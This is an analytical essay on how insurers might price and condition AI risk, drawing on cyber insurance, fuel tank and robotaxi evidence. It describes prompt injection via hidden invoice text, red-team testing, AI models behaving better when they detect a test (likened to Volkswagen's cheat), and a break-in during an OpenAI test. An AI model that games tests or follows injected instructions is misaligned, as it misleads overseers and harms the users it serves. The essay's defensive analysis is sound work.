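In 2002 California passed a law that made companies tell people when someone had stolen their data. Customers sued, and insurers began to cover the legal costs. Ten years later the Department of Homeland Security held a roundtable on how to expand the market for this insurance. Officials hoped that insurers would learn from claims which precautions worked, give discounts to companies that took them and update their requirements every year, faster than any regulator could.

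Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *Why Liability and Insurance Won’t Save AI*, argue that insurers did very little of this. Insurers had poor data because companies kept most attacks secret, and past data was little help in predicting what hackers would try next. A surge of ransomware claims in 2019 and 2020 surprised insurers. Daniel Schwarcz also wrote the sceptical paper with Abraham, and Josephine Wolff studies cybersecurity policy.

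Insurers judged each customer mainly by a long questionnaire. A company could truthfully answer that it used multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password, even if some old accounts didn't have it. Insurers couldn't tell good security from bad by the answers, so most set premiums by revenue and industry, and a company that spent money on security paid the same premium as before.

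Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) write in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* that insurers could have made better checks, but brokers and customers wanted light ones, and an insurer that insisted on more could lose business to a rival. Insurers also lacked evidence about which precautions to demand. Lawyers overseeing investigations sometimes didn't want anyone to record a victim's safeguards, in case an opponent used the record in court.

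Schwarcz and Wolff expect the same result or a worse one from AI insurance. AI systems are harder to assess than ordinary networks, and experts agree on little beyond broad ideas such as audits and testing. Insurers may require "symbolic safeguards" that help in court but don't make a system safer. They conclude that governments should require companies to report AI harms and carry out audits and tests now, instead of waiting for insurers. Schwarcz and Wolff make exceptions for narrow risks with plenty of data, such as crashes of self-driving cars, and admit that regulators will struggle with many of the same questions as insurers.

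They describe convincingly how insurers behaved, but this does not quite show that insurance left security unchanged. Showing that would require comparing similar companies with and without insurance.

### Whether cyber insurance reduced losses

Trout's (2026) *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* replies that cyber insurers have recently improved. Many now scan their customers' systems continuously for weaknesses, and they have agreed on requirements including multi-factor authentication and software that detects intruders on individual computers. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* also links insurers' worries to the spread of multi-factor authentication. Trout adds that even a crude premium discourages excessive activity because it rises with a company's size. That might slow a developer's expansion, but it gives them no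 reason to make each system safer.

Scanning a customer's systems from outside improves on a questionnaire because the customer can't misreport what the scanner detects. It reveals out-of-date software on a public website, but not an old account without a second login step. CSIS is more critical of the progress so far, noting that cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature and never developed a proper way to verify customers' controls.

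Trout and colleagues ranked the 20 largest American cyber insurance groups by loss ratio, the share of premiums that an insurer pays out in claims. The gap between the best five and the worst five was 53 percentage points in 2019 and 74 points in 2020, when ransomware surged. They take the gap as a sign that disciplined insurers had fewer and smaller claims.

Luck alone could produce the same gaps. Suppose 20 equally skilled insurers expect the same loss ratio, but chance varies their results with a standard deviation of 22 points. If the results are normally distributed, the luckiest five will finish about 53 points below the unluckiest five. If a wave of ransomware raises the standard deviation to 30 points, the gap grows to about 73. Nobody knows how much of the actual gaps came from luck, but ranking insurers by their results guarantees some gap. It would be better evidence if the same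 insurers had the lowest loss ratios year after year. Trout and colleagues name two insurers, Beazley and Corvus, that combine insurance with security services and report low loss ratios.

A low loss ratio can also come from high prices or choosing safe customers. An insurer with $60m of claims has a loss ratio of 60% if it collects $100m in premiums and 40% if it collects $150m, even if its customers' security is the same. Trout and colleagues argue that accurate pricing can't explain the whole spread in loss ratios, but their data don't separate the causes.

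Their other figures come from Germany, where losses to insured businesses rose by about 70% over four years while losses across the economy rose by 250%. They call this a survey of German businesses, but the report they cite, Allianz Commercial's *Cyber security resilience 2025* (2025), attributes the 70% figure to the insurance industry and compares it with the growth in the economic impact of cybercrime. These may be quite different measures. If the 70% figure counts only what insurers paid, a company with €1m of cover whose loss grew from €1m to €3m would show no increase. Insured companies were probably also safer to begin with, because insurers turn away those with weak security. Allianz has a commercial interest in crediting insurance for the difference, since it sells this cover.

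Insurers in Britain paid out 230% more for cyber incidents in 2024 than in 2023, according to Security Management's *Malware and Ransomware Are to Blame*. Total payouts are a poor measure of security because they can rise when hackers do more damage, when more companies buy insurance, or both.

Cyber insurers probably spread a few useful precautions, though late. Trout and colleagues think earlier pressure for multi-factor authentication might have reduced the ransomware surge, but competition for customers kept insurers from insisting on it. Abraham and Sharkey (2026), in *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence*, are more optimistic and expect AI cover to grow as cyber cover did. Their evidence is the size of the cyber market, which shows that companies wanted the product but doesn't show whether it made them safer.

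### What an AI insurer can require now

An insurer can't simply reuse its cyber requirements for AI. Erin Kenneally, who runs a company that supplies evidence to AI underwriters, examined 357 publicly reported AI incidents from about April 2025 to March 2026. *AI Exclusions Are Spreading* (Hinton, 2026) reports that no standard cyber precaution would have helped in 329 of them. Public reports are not a representative sample, and Kenneally has a commercial interest in the finding, but the reason for it is straightforward. A second login step, for example, verifies who is using a system but doesn't check whether an authorised system's answer is true.

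Underwriters may not realise how much they need to ask customers about AI risk. Nearly half of those surveyed at Lloyd's thought their customers managed it adequately, but only one in five businesses in a separate survey had a mature system for governing autonomous agents.

If a bookkeeping firm uses an AI agent to pay its clients' bills, an insurer could start with an audit of what the agent can access, who is responsible for it and how the firm would stop it in an emergency. Trout and colleagues suggest two rounds of auditing, with time in between for the firm to fix what the auditor found.

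The auditor has to look at how a safeguard works, because a form that records only whether the firm "has protection" would not distinguish a weak safeguard from a strong one. For example, a firm can protect its agent from hidden instructions in an invoice with a filter meant to recognise hostile text, but a clever attacker can get past it. Building the agent so that text from an invoice can't change which commands the agent carries out gives a much firmer guarantee.

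Adversarial testing, or red teaming, means attacking a system on purpose to find out how it fails. It can reveal large differences between similar products. When researchers tried to extract copyrighted text from several companies' models of comparable ability, some models reproduced far more of it than others. Testers could send the bookkeeping firm's agent 1,000 fake invoices with hidden instructions. If the agent resists them all, the insurer can be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.3% of similar attacks would succeed. If the firm receives 2,000 hostile invoices a year, that still allows for as many as six losses. The insurer would need about 6,000 tests without a failure to reduce that to one. Software can run that many cheaply, but the result holds only if real attackers use similar methods.

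The insurer should also require logs, because an agent can keep running normally while its answers are wrong. Without logs, the firm may not notice the errors for months, and the insurer can't check whether the firm followed the other conditions.

Human approval works best when people have little to approve. A reviewer who checks 400 payments in an eight-hour day has just over a minute for each. If the agent needs approval only for payments to new bank accounts, and there are 20 a day, the reviewer has time to phone each supplier.

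The firm should retest the agent whenever it changes the model, the agent's instructions or the tools the agent can use. Even with quarterly tests, which are better than annual ones, a firm that switches models the day after a test could run the new model for three months before anyone examines it. The insurer could also ask the firm to use a fixed version of the model, or to run a short daily test that would detect an unannounced update.

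### How three standards treat false outputs

An insurer can write its own safety conditions or require customers to meet a published standard, as property insurers did with Underwriters Laboratories. Trout and colleagues compare how several standards deal with hallucinations, the false statements that a model presents as fact. Trout and two co-authors work for AIUC, which wrote one of the standards. They disclose this and also list that standard's disadvantages. ISO 42001 comes from the International Organization for Standardization, not the Insurance Services Office.

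| Standard | Who wrote it | What it contains on false outputs | Who checks | How often it changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIUC-1 (2025) | AIUC, an insurance startup | Specific safeguards, such as citations for users and filters that compare answers with source material | Independent testers; the system must reach a set score | Quarterly |
| ISO 42001 (2023) | International Organization for Standardization, a private body | No mention of hallucinations; the company defines and documents its own checks | Auditors, who certify the company's management system | Probably about every five years |
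| AI Risk Management Framework (2023) | National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency | A supplement names the hazard and recommends ways to measure and reduce it | Nobody; the framework is voluntary and offers no certificate | Every few years |

Suppose a tax helpline's chatbot gives false answers 5% of the time. To satisfy ISO 42001, the company might write a procedure for checking 20 answers before each release, and then follow it. About 36% of these checks would find no false answers, and an auditor could still confirm that the company had followed its procedure. Under the NIST framework, the company could choose a much better test, or none. Under AIUC-1, it would have to pass a test set by someone else, so the protection would depend on how hard that test is.

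AIUC sets the threshold for passing AIUC-1 and also sells policies on behalf of other insurers, so it would lose customers if the threshold were strict. An insurer that relies on AIUC-1 should therefore use its own claims data to check whether companies that pass have fewer losses.

The best standard for preventing false answers may not be the best for winning lawsuits. Trout and colleagues expect American courts to pay more attention to NIST's framework than to ISO 42001, because judges and claimants prefer free guidance from a government body. An insurer could therefore save on legal costs by having customers document that they follow the framework, even if their chatbots make as many mistakes as before. Schwarcz and Wolff fear this sort of symbolic safeguard.

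### One condition, from proposal form to refused claim

A hypothetical claim against the bookkeeping firm shows how an insurer would enforce a condition. In January, the firm truthfully states on its proposal form, the application for a policy, that a person approves every payment above $10,000 before the agent sends it. The underwriter makes this a condition for the whole year and requires a log of who approved each payment. An auditor checks 50 payments and finds an approval for each.

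In June the staff fall behind, so a manager raises the threshold to $50,000 without telling the insurer. In September a fraudster sends an invoice with hidden text that gives new bank details for a supplier. The agent pays $40,000, and the client sues the firm, which makes a claim on its policy. The insurer's claims adjuster finds no approval in the log and sees from the settings when the threshold changed, so the insurer refuses to pay.

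If the insurer had relied only on the form, its case would be weak because the answer was true in January. It needs the wording that kept the condition in force all year. The firm might argue that a hurried reviewer would have approved the invoice anyway. In Britain, an insurer generally can't rely on a breach that could not have made the loss more likely, but a missing approval clearly could have. American rules vary by state.

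Cyber insurers have enforced conditions in a similar way. In 2022 Travelers asked a court to cancel the policy of International Control Services, an electronics company that had suffered a ransomware attack. Travelers said the company had overstated its use of multi-factor authentication when it applied for the policy, and the company agreed to the cancellation.

An insurer that sets many conditions and checks them only after a loss can collect premiums from careless customers and then refuse their claims. The refusal comes too late to prevent the harm, and if the bookkeeping firm has no money, its client bears the loss. *AI Insurance Won't Save You*, on the Shostack + Friends Blog, predicts that no customer will ever receive a payout from AI insurance. That prediction goes too far, because an insurer known for never paying would struggle to sell policies.

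An automatic alert in June would have given the insurer three months to get the old threshold restored. Trout and colleagues propose that insurers obtain this kind of information from developers and cloud companies. It could include which model version a customer uses, whether its filters are on, and whether requests for human approval appear when they should.

### How conditions fail

An insurer can often tell from the records when a condition has turned into box-ticking. If the bookkeeping firm's reviewers approved all 5,000 requests last year and took four seconds over each, they weren't reviewing them. The insurer could also slip in some fake invoices and count how many the reviewers catch, or compare the claims of certified and uncertified customers. If the two groups have similar businesses and similar losses, the certificate probably shows only that a company completed the paperwork.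 A difference in losses would be harder to interpret, because careful companies are more likely to seek a certificate.

A system may also behave better in a test than in use. Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that detected official emissions tests and reduced pollution only during them. Researchers exposed the problem by measuring emissions on the road. AI models can often distinguish a test from real work, even if nobody programmed them to, and a company can tune its system to questions it has seen before. In either case, the failure rate will be higher in real use than in the test. An insurer can look for this gap by checking a random sample of real work, or by writing new test questions of the same difficulty and seeing whether the score drops.

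Certificates go out of date when the model changes. Suppose the bookkeeping firm passes its test in March and adopts a new model in April. The new model may well be better on average but still fail in ways nobody tested for. The insurer can spot the outdated certificate by comparing its model version with the one in the log, provided it checks before a claim. If it doesn't, the first sign may be a run of complaints soon after the switch.

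### Whether conditions on deployers reach the developer

The bookkeeping firm can limit what its agent does, but it can't retrain the model. AIUC-1 reflects this division, as it contains no requirements for the developer that supplies the model. A condition on deployers can influence the developer only if deployers switch to another developer or ask for changes to the product.

A single insurer has little leverage over a developer through the customers it covers. Suppose a developer earns $10bn a year from business customers, and an insurer that distrusts its model covers customers who provide 1% of that. If they all switch to another model, the developer loses $100m. If several insurers got customers who provide 30% of its revenue to switch, it would lose $3bn and would probably fix the problem. However, Trout points out that American antitrust law exempts much of what insurers do, but not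 boycotts. Insurers would face less legal risk if each decided separately to use the same published standard. Few developers make the most capable models, so customers might also prefer changing insurers to changing models.

Requests for product features are more likely to succeed. If many deployers need fixed model versions, detailed logs and approval steps to get insurance, a developer can sell more by offering them. These features make a model safer to use, but they don't change how the developer trains it or decides when to release it.

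A common exclusion weakens even this influence. Trout and colleagues recommend that, for now, insurers exclude losses caused by failures of the underlying model, because one failure could affect thousands of customers at once. An insurer with that exclusion does not pay for these losses, so it has little reason to press the developer to improve the model.

The break-in at Hugging Face happened during a test that OpenAI was running itself, mostly with an unreleased model, so no condition on deployers could have prevented it. Only an insurer that covered OpenAI could have set conditions for that test, such as requiring staff to stop it when a monitor raises an alarm.

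To set and check conditions like these, the insurer would need far more access than a customer has. It would want to test models before release, with and without their filters, and to read the models' reasoning and the records of what they do inside the company. It would also need to see the developer's test results and incident reports, and to interview the people who can halt a test. Much of this information is commercially sensitive, so the insurer's inspectors would probably have to work on the developer's premises under strict confidentiality.

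An insurer has a financial reason to inspect an AI developer only if it sells that developer a large policy. An inspection that used $400,000 worth of computing, as METR's did, would cost less than 3% of a $15m premium, but eight times the premium of a deployer that pays $50,000 for $1m of cover.

The developer may still refuse an inspection, because a claimant's lawyers might obtain whatever the inspectors write down, including warnings that the developer ignored. The developer would be more likely to agree if the law kept inspection reports out of court, but victims would then lose some of the evidence they need to prove negligence.

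## Setting a premium that responds to safety

After inspecting an AI system, an insurer still has to set a premium based on what it learned. If the premium barely falls when the system gets safer, it gives the policyholder little reason to improve safety, as with the developer that had a flat premium and skipped the extra testing.

### Calculating the premium

The basic calculation multiplies three numbers:

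expected loss = probability of failure × average cost of a failure × usage.

Suppose a company's AI agent takes 2,000,000 actions a year, fails harmfully once in 100,000 actions, and does $15,000 of damage each time. The insurer expects 20 failures and $300,000 of claims. If 35% of the premium goes to expenses and profit, the other 65% has to cover the claims, so the premium is $300,000 ÷ 0.65, or about $462,000, which is 23 cents per action.

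A control that halves the failures would halve the premium, saving the company about $231,000 a year if the insurer sees the control. That figure assumes that the insurer's expenses and profit also halve, but a safe system costs about as much to inspect as a dangerous one. If expenses and profit stayed the same, the company would save only the $150,000 that comes from fewer claims.

Trout and colleagues use a longer formula that also adjusts for the system's features, the industry and the chance that many policyholders fail at once. They suggest estimating the cost of a failure from similar human mistakes, since bad financial advice does the same damage whether a person or a chatbot gives it. Insurers can use red teaming to estimate how bad the worst case might be. If testers can't trick an agent into sending money, the insurer has less reason to fear a very large claim.

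Insurers usually estimate usage from a company's size or revenue, and these estimates can be badly wrong. Suppose a second company has the same revenue but its agent takes only 200,000 actions a year. Accurate premiums would be $462,000 for the first company and $46,000 for the second, but an insurer that can't tell them apart might charge each $254,000. The light user would probably drop its cover, leaving the insurer with a heavy user that pays too little. Model providers already count their customers' requests, so Trout and colleagues propose that insurers get usage figures from them, much as some car insurers collect driving data. Charging by the action would still not reward care unless the price per action fell as the agent got safer.

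### How far an insurer trusts one company's claims

Suppose the insurer doesn't know about the control and sees only that claims fell from 20 last year to 10 this year. The company may have become safer or may have been lucky. A company that changed nothing would still have 15 or fewer claims about one year in six.

Insurers allow for luck by credibility weighting, which mixes the premium that a company's own record suggests with the average premium for similar companies:

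premium = Z × premium from own record + (1 − Z) × average premium.

The weight Z runs from 0 to 1. Under one common rule, a company's record gets full weight only if it is large enough for the number of claims to fall within 5% of its long-run average 90% of the time. When claims arrive independently, that takes 1,082 claims. For smaller records, Z is the square root of the ratio of expected claims to 1,082, so a company with 20 expected claims gets a weight of 0.136. Its premium would be $231,000 based on its record alone, and the average is $462,000, so it pays about $430,000. The control now saves it $31,000 in premium instead of $231,000. If the control costs $50,000 a year, that saving no longer covers it, although the control prevents $150,000 of claims.

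A longer record raises the weight slowly. Five years of claims would bring it to 0.30 and the saving to about $70,000. Reaching full weight would take 54 years, and by then most of the claims would come from models that nobody uses any more. To reach it in a single year, the agent would have to take about 108 million actions. The insurer needs even more claims if some failures cost far more than others.

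This rule may be too cautious for AI because it ignores how much companies' failure rates differ. Bühlmann credibility instead sets the weight Z at n ÷ (n + k), where n is the expected number of claims and k is smaller when companies differ more. If companies' true failure rates have a standard deviation of 10% of the average, k is 100 and a company with 20 expected claims gets a weight of 0.17. At 50%, k is 4 and the weight is 0.83, which would cut the company's premium by about $192,000. Trout and colleagues argue that two systems built on the same model can fail at very different rates, depending on their safeguards and the work they do. If so, insurers should give a company's own claims more weight than the 1,082 rule does. They would first need claims data from many companies to learn how widely failure rates vary.

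### Disasters that have not happened yet

An insurer can learn little about a developer's catastrophic risk from a record with no catastrophes. Under the rule of three, after n years without an event, the insurer can be 95% confident only that the yearly chance is below about 3/n. Ten developers with three clean years each provide 30 developer-years, which puts that limit at about 10%. If an accident would do $100m of harm, expected losses could still be anywhere from almost nothing to about $10m a year for each developer.

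In the first worked example, extra testing cut the chance of such an accident from 5% to 2%, which justified a $3m discount. Thirty developer-years without such an accident would happen 55% of the time if every developer did the testing, and 21% of the time if none did. A clean record of that length is therefore only weak evidence that developers did the testing, and poor grounds for the discount. An insurer would need 60 clean developer-years to rule out a 5% chance and 150 to rule out 2%, and the developers would have to keep building similarly dangerous models throughout.

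According to Leung and colleagues, one condition for insuring a risk is being able to assess the probability and severity of a loss. Insurers have sometimes done this with expert judgment instead of statistics. Trout and colleagues report that nuclear insurers vary their premiums by up to about 40% based on engineers' reports about a plant's safety. Accidents are too rare to easily check whether 40% is the right amount, but the discount at least depends on something the plant's owner can improve.

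### Test results in place of claims

Trout and colleagues want AI insurers to use test results in a similar way. Testers would run an agent through tasks like those it does in deployment and count its failures. A test measures the system the company is about to use, whereas claims reflect how past systems behaved, often averaged over many companies.

Two million simulated actions would cost $20,000 at one cent each and produce about as many failures as a year of real use, without hurting anyone. But producing 1,082 failures would take about 108 million actions and cost more than $1m, over twice the premium. Testers can spend much less if they know where an agent goes wrong. If all its failures come from 1% of its tasks, such as refunds in foreign currencies, they can test only those and get 1,082 failures for about $11,000.

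The number of failures in a test predicts losses only if the test has the same mix of easy and awkward tasks as the real work, the company uses the tested version, the agent behaves the same way in both settings, and failures lead to claims at a fairly steady rate. An agent that often misspells customers' names could score worse than one that occasionally pays the wrong supplier, yet cost the insurer far less. Trout and colleagues therefore consider general benchmarks useful for sorting applicants but less useful for pricing a particular system.

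An insurer can check whether scores predict losses by comparing them with later claims. Suppose it covers 200 companies that average 20 claims a year, and divides them into a high-scoring half and a low-scoring half. If the scores didn't predict claims, each half would have about 2,000. Chance would seldom produce a gap between the halves of more than about 125 claims, or about 300 if the companies' true failure rates varied widely. If the high scorers had 1,600 claims and the low scorers 2,400, the scores would clearly be useful. The insurer could learn this within a year, even though any one company's claims would be weak evidence. It could then offer a new customer a discount based on its score alone.

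Insurers don't seem to have this evidence yet. Trout and colleagues expect the first years of auditing to show which tests predict claims best. Until then, a large discount for a good score is partly a guess, though so is a premium based on revenue.

### What happened when Michigan stopped charging every fuel tank the same

Gas stations provide unusually clear evidence that premiums can change behavior. In the late 1980s, new federal rules required owners of underground fuel tanks to show that they could pay to clean up a leak and compensate anyone it harmed. Michigan, Illinois and Indiana created state funds to cover these costs. Owners typically paid such funds about $100 a year per tank, regardless of the tank's age or condition, and a fuel tax covered most of the rest.

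By the mid-1990s, the funds in Michigan and Illinois had run out of money. Illinois raised its fuel tax and kept its fund. Michigan closed its fund to new claims, and from July 1995 tank owners there had to buy private insurance. Private insurers charged according to risk. One insurer's 2004 prices ranged from $185 a year for a new double-walled tank to $1,850 for a single-walled tank more than 35 years old, with a surcharge of 10% to 20% after a leak.

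Yin, Kunreuther and White (2011), in *Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort*, compared reported leaks in the three states before and after the change:

| State | Cover after mid-1995 | Yearly leaks per 100 sites, 1990–94 | Yearly leaks per 100 sites, 1996–2003 | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | Private insurance, priced by risk | 6.51 | 2.56 | 61% |
| Illinois | State fund, flat fee | 5.23 | 2.82 | 46% |
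| Indiana | State fund, flat fee | 3.62 | 1.84 | 49% |

Leaks fell in all three states, partly because federal rules required owners to protect old tanks from corrosion by the end of 1998. But Michigan's rate fell by 1.53 more leaks per 100 sites than Illinois's did. Yin and colleagues calculate that the change prevented more than 3,000 leaks over eight years and saved about $400m in cleanup costs.

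That calculation assumes that Michigan's rate would otherwise have fallen by the same number of leaks per 100 sites as Illinois's. Michigan started with older tanks and more leaks, so it had more room to improve. If its rate would otherwise have fallen by the same percentage as Illinois's, the change prevented about 2,000 leaks, which is still a large effect.

The premiums were high enough to make replacing old tanks worthwhile. Replacing three 25-year-old single-walled tanks a year early saved a station about $3,300 in premiums, and Yin and colleagues estimate that it cost the owner about $2,700. An owner covered by a state fund had the same cost but no saving on premiums. A double-walled replacement cost up to $3,000 more than a basic one but saved over $5,300 in premiums during its life, after discounting.

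Owners appear to have responded. Among sites that stayed open throughout the period, the average number of tanks fell by 16% in Michigan and hardly changed in Illinois. These sites account for about half of Michigan's extra improvement over Illinois, and sites that closed account for the rest. The sites that closed in Michigan had been more likely to leak, although the state did not lose a larger share of its sites than Illinois did.

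Some owners with private insurance may have hidden leaks to avoid the surcharge. Yin and colleagues doubt that many did, because the fine for not reporting a leak was $11,000 a day and buyers normally test the soil before purchasing a site. The result also depends on one change in one state. Nine other states had since closed their funds, and the researchers wanted someone to repeat the study there.

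A companion study, *Can Environmental Insurance Succeed Where Other Strategies Fail?* (Yin, Pfaff and Kunreuther, 2011), also found that insurance reduced leaks. According to R Street Institute's *Insurance markets in environmental regulation*, it estimated that the switch prevented about 65% of the leaks otherwise expected, a bigger reduction than in the main study. Both studies compare private insurance with state funds, so they are better evidence for pricing by risk than for having insurance at all.

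An insurer would struggle to price AI this way. A tank's age and number of walls are easy to check and stay the same between inspections, and their connection to leaks is well understood. The closest equivalents for an AI agent are simple facts about what it can do, such as whether it can send money without a person's approval.

Cyber insurers offer discounts of up to 25% to customers with excellent security, according to Trout and colleagues, although most have set premiums mainly by revenue and industry. On the $462,000 premium, 25% is about $115,000. A company would not spend $140,000 on the control to get that discount, even though the control prevents $150,000 of claims. The nuclear insurers' 40% discount would be worth about $185,000, which is enough to justify the spending. An insurer may offer a discount because it values a precaution or wants customers who already take it, so the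 discount is not evidence that anyone took the precaution to get it. The Michigan study is more useful for this reason.

### Driverless cars

Driverless cars are the best example so far of insurers pricing what an AI system does. The robotaxi company Waymo (2023) announced the results of a study led by Swiss Re, a large reinsurer. Waymo's cars had driven 3.8 million miles in San Francisco and Phoenix with nobody at the wheel, and had caused no claims for bodily injury. Human drivers in the comparison had 1.11 such claims per million miles, or about four over the same distance, and at that rate there was only a 1.5% chance of having none. By the rule of three, however, the study could rule out only rates above 0.79 per million miles, 29% below the human rate.

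A second study by Swiss Re and Waymo, published in December 2024, gave a much firmer answer because it covered more miles, 25.3 million in total. Waymo had two injury claims where human drivers would have had about 26. Waymo's employees helped write both studies, but the figures for human drivers came from Swiss Re's own records. Claims are also a better guide for liability insurers than crash counts, since they measure what insurers have to pay for.

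The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which insurers fund, has since examined Waymo's crashes independently. Its *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) covers about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. Waymo had 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers, counting only crashes that a person would normally report to the police. The reduction ranged from 76% in Phoenix to 35% in San Francisco, but in Austin, where Waymo had driven much less, it had 4% more crashes per mile than human drivers.

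Waymo had 64 of these crashes, and human drivers would have had about 200, still far fewer than the 1,082 needed for full credibility. Under the standard credibility rule, an insurer that expected 200 crashes would give Waymo's record a weight of 0.43 and reduce its estimate of the crash rate by about 29%, rather than the observed 68%. The cost of each crash may also differ, because a minor bump can damage a driverless car's expensive sensors. *IIHS Says Waymo Data Point to Lower Crash Rates in Limited Deployments* (Washington, 2026) reports that NAMIC, a trade association of mutual insurers, wants credible data on the frequency, severity and causes of losses, and on repair costs, before insurers charge different rates for automated miles.

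In January 2026, Lemonade introduced policies that cut its per-mile rate by about 50% while a customer uses Tesla's Full Self-Driving system, which a driver must still supervise, according to Bloomberg's *Insurer Lemonade Pitches Tesla Drivers Cheaper Rates for FSD Use* (2026). To set the price, Lemonade uses data from the car to tell when the system is on and which software version it has, InsideEVs explains. The offer began in Arizona and spread to Oregon, Indiana and Colorado, according to EMARKETER's *Lemonade’s Tesla discount tests a new model for auto insurance*. In October, Lemonade (2026) extended it to Teslas with older hardware.

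Electrek reports that Tesla's own insurance business offers a discount of at most 10%, on only some parts of the cover, to customers who use the system for at least half their driving. Electrek exaggerates the difference when it calls Lemonade's discount five times as large, because that discount doesn't apply to Lemonade's base rate. If a driver pays $60 a month plus 6 cents a mile and drives 1,000 miles that month, half of them with the system on, the discount cuts the bill from $120 to $105, a saving of 12.5%.

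Lemonade reports far fewer accidents in its data when the system is on. But people probably use it more on easy roads and take over when driving gets difficult, which would make the software look safer than it is. Lemonade can allow for some of this because it knows how its customers drive. It will also lose money if the discount is too generous, but Trout notes that critics have documented insurers underpricing risks to gain market share.

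The discount rewards drivers for turning the system on, not for supervising it carefully. It could do more to influence Tesla if Lemonade charged a different rate for each software version. An update that caused more crashes would then raise the premium of every customer who used it, giving them a reason to complain to Tesla or turn the system off.

Robotaxis give the developer a more direct incentive. Insurers have begun to price them by the mile, according to PYMNTS's *Insurers Price Robots by the Day, Robotaxis by the Mile* (2026). When the company that writes the software also runs the cars and pays the premium, it gets the whole benefit of making them safer.

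### What a chatbot or software agent lacks

A mile in Phoenix is similar enough to a mile in San Francisco for an insurer to count them together. An AI agent's actions can vary far more. Suppose 1,900,000 of the agent's 2,000,000 actions are replies to customers and 100,000 are payments. One in every 100,000 actions of each kind fails, but a bad reply costs $1,000 and a bad payment costs $281,000. Expected losses are $19,000 from replies and $281,000 from payments, for the original total of $300,000. If the company then has the agent make 200,000 payments and 1,800,000 replies, expected losses rise to $580,000. An insurer that charges by the action would still charge the same premium, because the total number of actions hasn't changed. To reflect the higher risk, it would have to count payments separately, which it could do if the company or its model provider shared records of the agent's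 tool calls.

Crashes are also hard to overlook because they damage cars and injure people, and the law requires companies to report those involving their automated vehicles. Even so, IIHS found that only 22% of the 736 public-road crashes it examined were comparable with those that people report to the police. It could calculate a rate only for Waymo, because no other company volunteered its mileage. Mistakes by a chatbot can be harder to notice, and someone who follows its bad medical advice may never learn that it was wrong. If one deployer's customers notice half of its agent's mistakes and another's notice a tenth, the first deployer could have five times as many claims even though their agents are equally safe. If its premium were based on those claims, it would pay more for making mistakes easier to find.

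IIHS could compare Waymo with 222 billion miles of human driving. To judge whether an AI bookkeeper is safer than a person, an insurer would need to know how often human bookkeepers pay the wrong supplier. It could use professional liability claims, but these leave out mistakes that a firm corrects or pays for without filing a claim.

A robotaxi company can also combine the records of all its cars, since they run similar software that the company controls. Two bookkeeping firms may use the same model with different instructions, tools and safeguards, so one firm's claims are only a rough guide to the other's risk. Each firm's own record is small, and neither firm controls the model. When the developer changes the model, both records become less useful for predicting future claims.

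The easiest software agents to price would therefore be the ones most like robotaxis. Suppose a company sells an agent that only processes refunds, and runs it for 500 shops. The insurer can charge per refund, learn about mistakes from the shops' accounts, and combine the records from all 500 shops. The company that pays the premium can also fix the agent. A general-purpose chatbot is much harder to price because the same product may suggest a recipe to one person and a drug dose to the next. For rare disasters caused by a developer's most advanced models, claims will be of little help for many years, so the premium would have to depend on inspections and tests.

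## Recovering claim payments from the developer through subrogation

A deployer's insurer can use premiums to reward the deployer for taking care, but only the developer can retrain the model. Through subrogation, the insurer can try to make the developer pay for failures that come from the model.

Suppose a food wholesaler uses an AI agent to run its cold stores. The developer updates the model, and the agent starts to dismiss temperature alarms as sensor faults. One weekend it switches off the refrigeration, and $5m of stock spoils. The wholesaler's first-party insurer pays the $5m. The developer is 60% at fault because it tested the update badly, and the wholesaler is 40% at fault because it had nobody on call to check the alarms.

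If the matter ended there, the developer would lose nothing and have little reason to test the next update more carefully. The wholesaler has no reason to sue, since it already has its money, but the insurer does, because the developer's share of the loss is $3m. Economists generally like subrogation because it puts the loss back on a company that could have prevented it, without paying the wholesaler twice. It can also make insurance cheaper. If such a loss has a 1% chance of happening each year, the insurer expects to pay $50,000 a year. If it recovers an average of $1.1m per loss after legal costs, it can lower the annual premium by $11,000.

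### From payment to lawsuit

An insurer normally gains the right to recover when it pays the claim, but courts may refuse recovery if its policy did not cover that claim. An insurer that pays a doubtful AI claim under silent cover to keep a good customer therefore gives the developer an extra defence.

The insurer should start collecting evidence before it pays. After an appliance fire, its investigator keeps the burnt appliance and invites the manufacturer to examine it before anyone takes it apart. An insurer that throws the appliance away may lose the case. For the cold stores, the insurer needs the agent's logs, the alarm records, the wholesaler's instructions and the exact version of the model. The wholesaler can supply everything except the model, so the insurer should write to the developer at once and ask it to keep a copy of that version.

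That letter also gives the developer notice of the claim. The contract may then require the two sides to negotiate. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* allow 45 days for this before either side can go to arbitration, and OpenAI's services agreement of May 2025 allows 60.

If the talks fail, the insurer sues or begins an arbitration with the same rights the wholesaler had, and faces the same defences. The time limit usually runs from the date of the loss, even if the insurer took a year to pay. If the wholesaler has already dropped its claim in exchange for six months of free service, the insurer generally can't revive the claim, though it may be able to recover its payment from the wholesaler for breaching the policy.

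A liability insurer that has paid an injured outsider on the deployer's behalf instead seeks contribution, meaning the developer's share of the damages, or indemnity, meaning the full amount. These claims have their own rules, which can be harder to satisfy.

### Limits on the insurer's claim

A policyholder can give up its right to recover from others before a loss, and many do so without thinking about insurance. If the wholesaler's contract caps the developer's liability at $0.3m, the insurer can recover at most that amount. If the contract waives subrogation, the insurer recovers nothing. Property policies commonly let policyholders sign such waivers before a loss, but not after.

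Under the "made-whole" rule in many American states, an insurer also has to wait until its policyholder has recovered its whole loss before sharing in any recovery, unless the policy clearly provides otherwise. Suppose the spoiled stock was worth $6m and the policy paid its $5m limit. The developer's 60% share would be $3.6m, of which the wholesaler would take the first $1m and the insurer the remaining $2.6m. With a $0.3m cap, the wholesaler would take the full amount, so the insurer would have no reason to sue.

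A similar conflict held up the settlement of about $4bn over the 2023 Maui fires. Insurers had paid out more than $2bn and wanted to sue the electricity company and other defendants themselves. In February 2025 Hawaii's Supreme Court ruled that, once the victims had settled, insurers could seek repayment only from their own policyholders' share of the settlement. The ruling left more of a limited sum for the victims.

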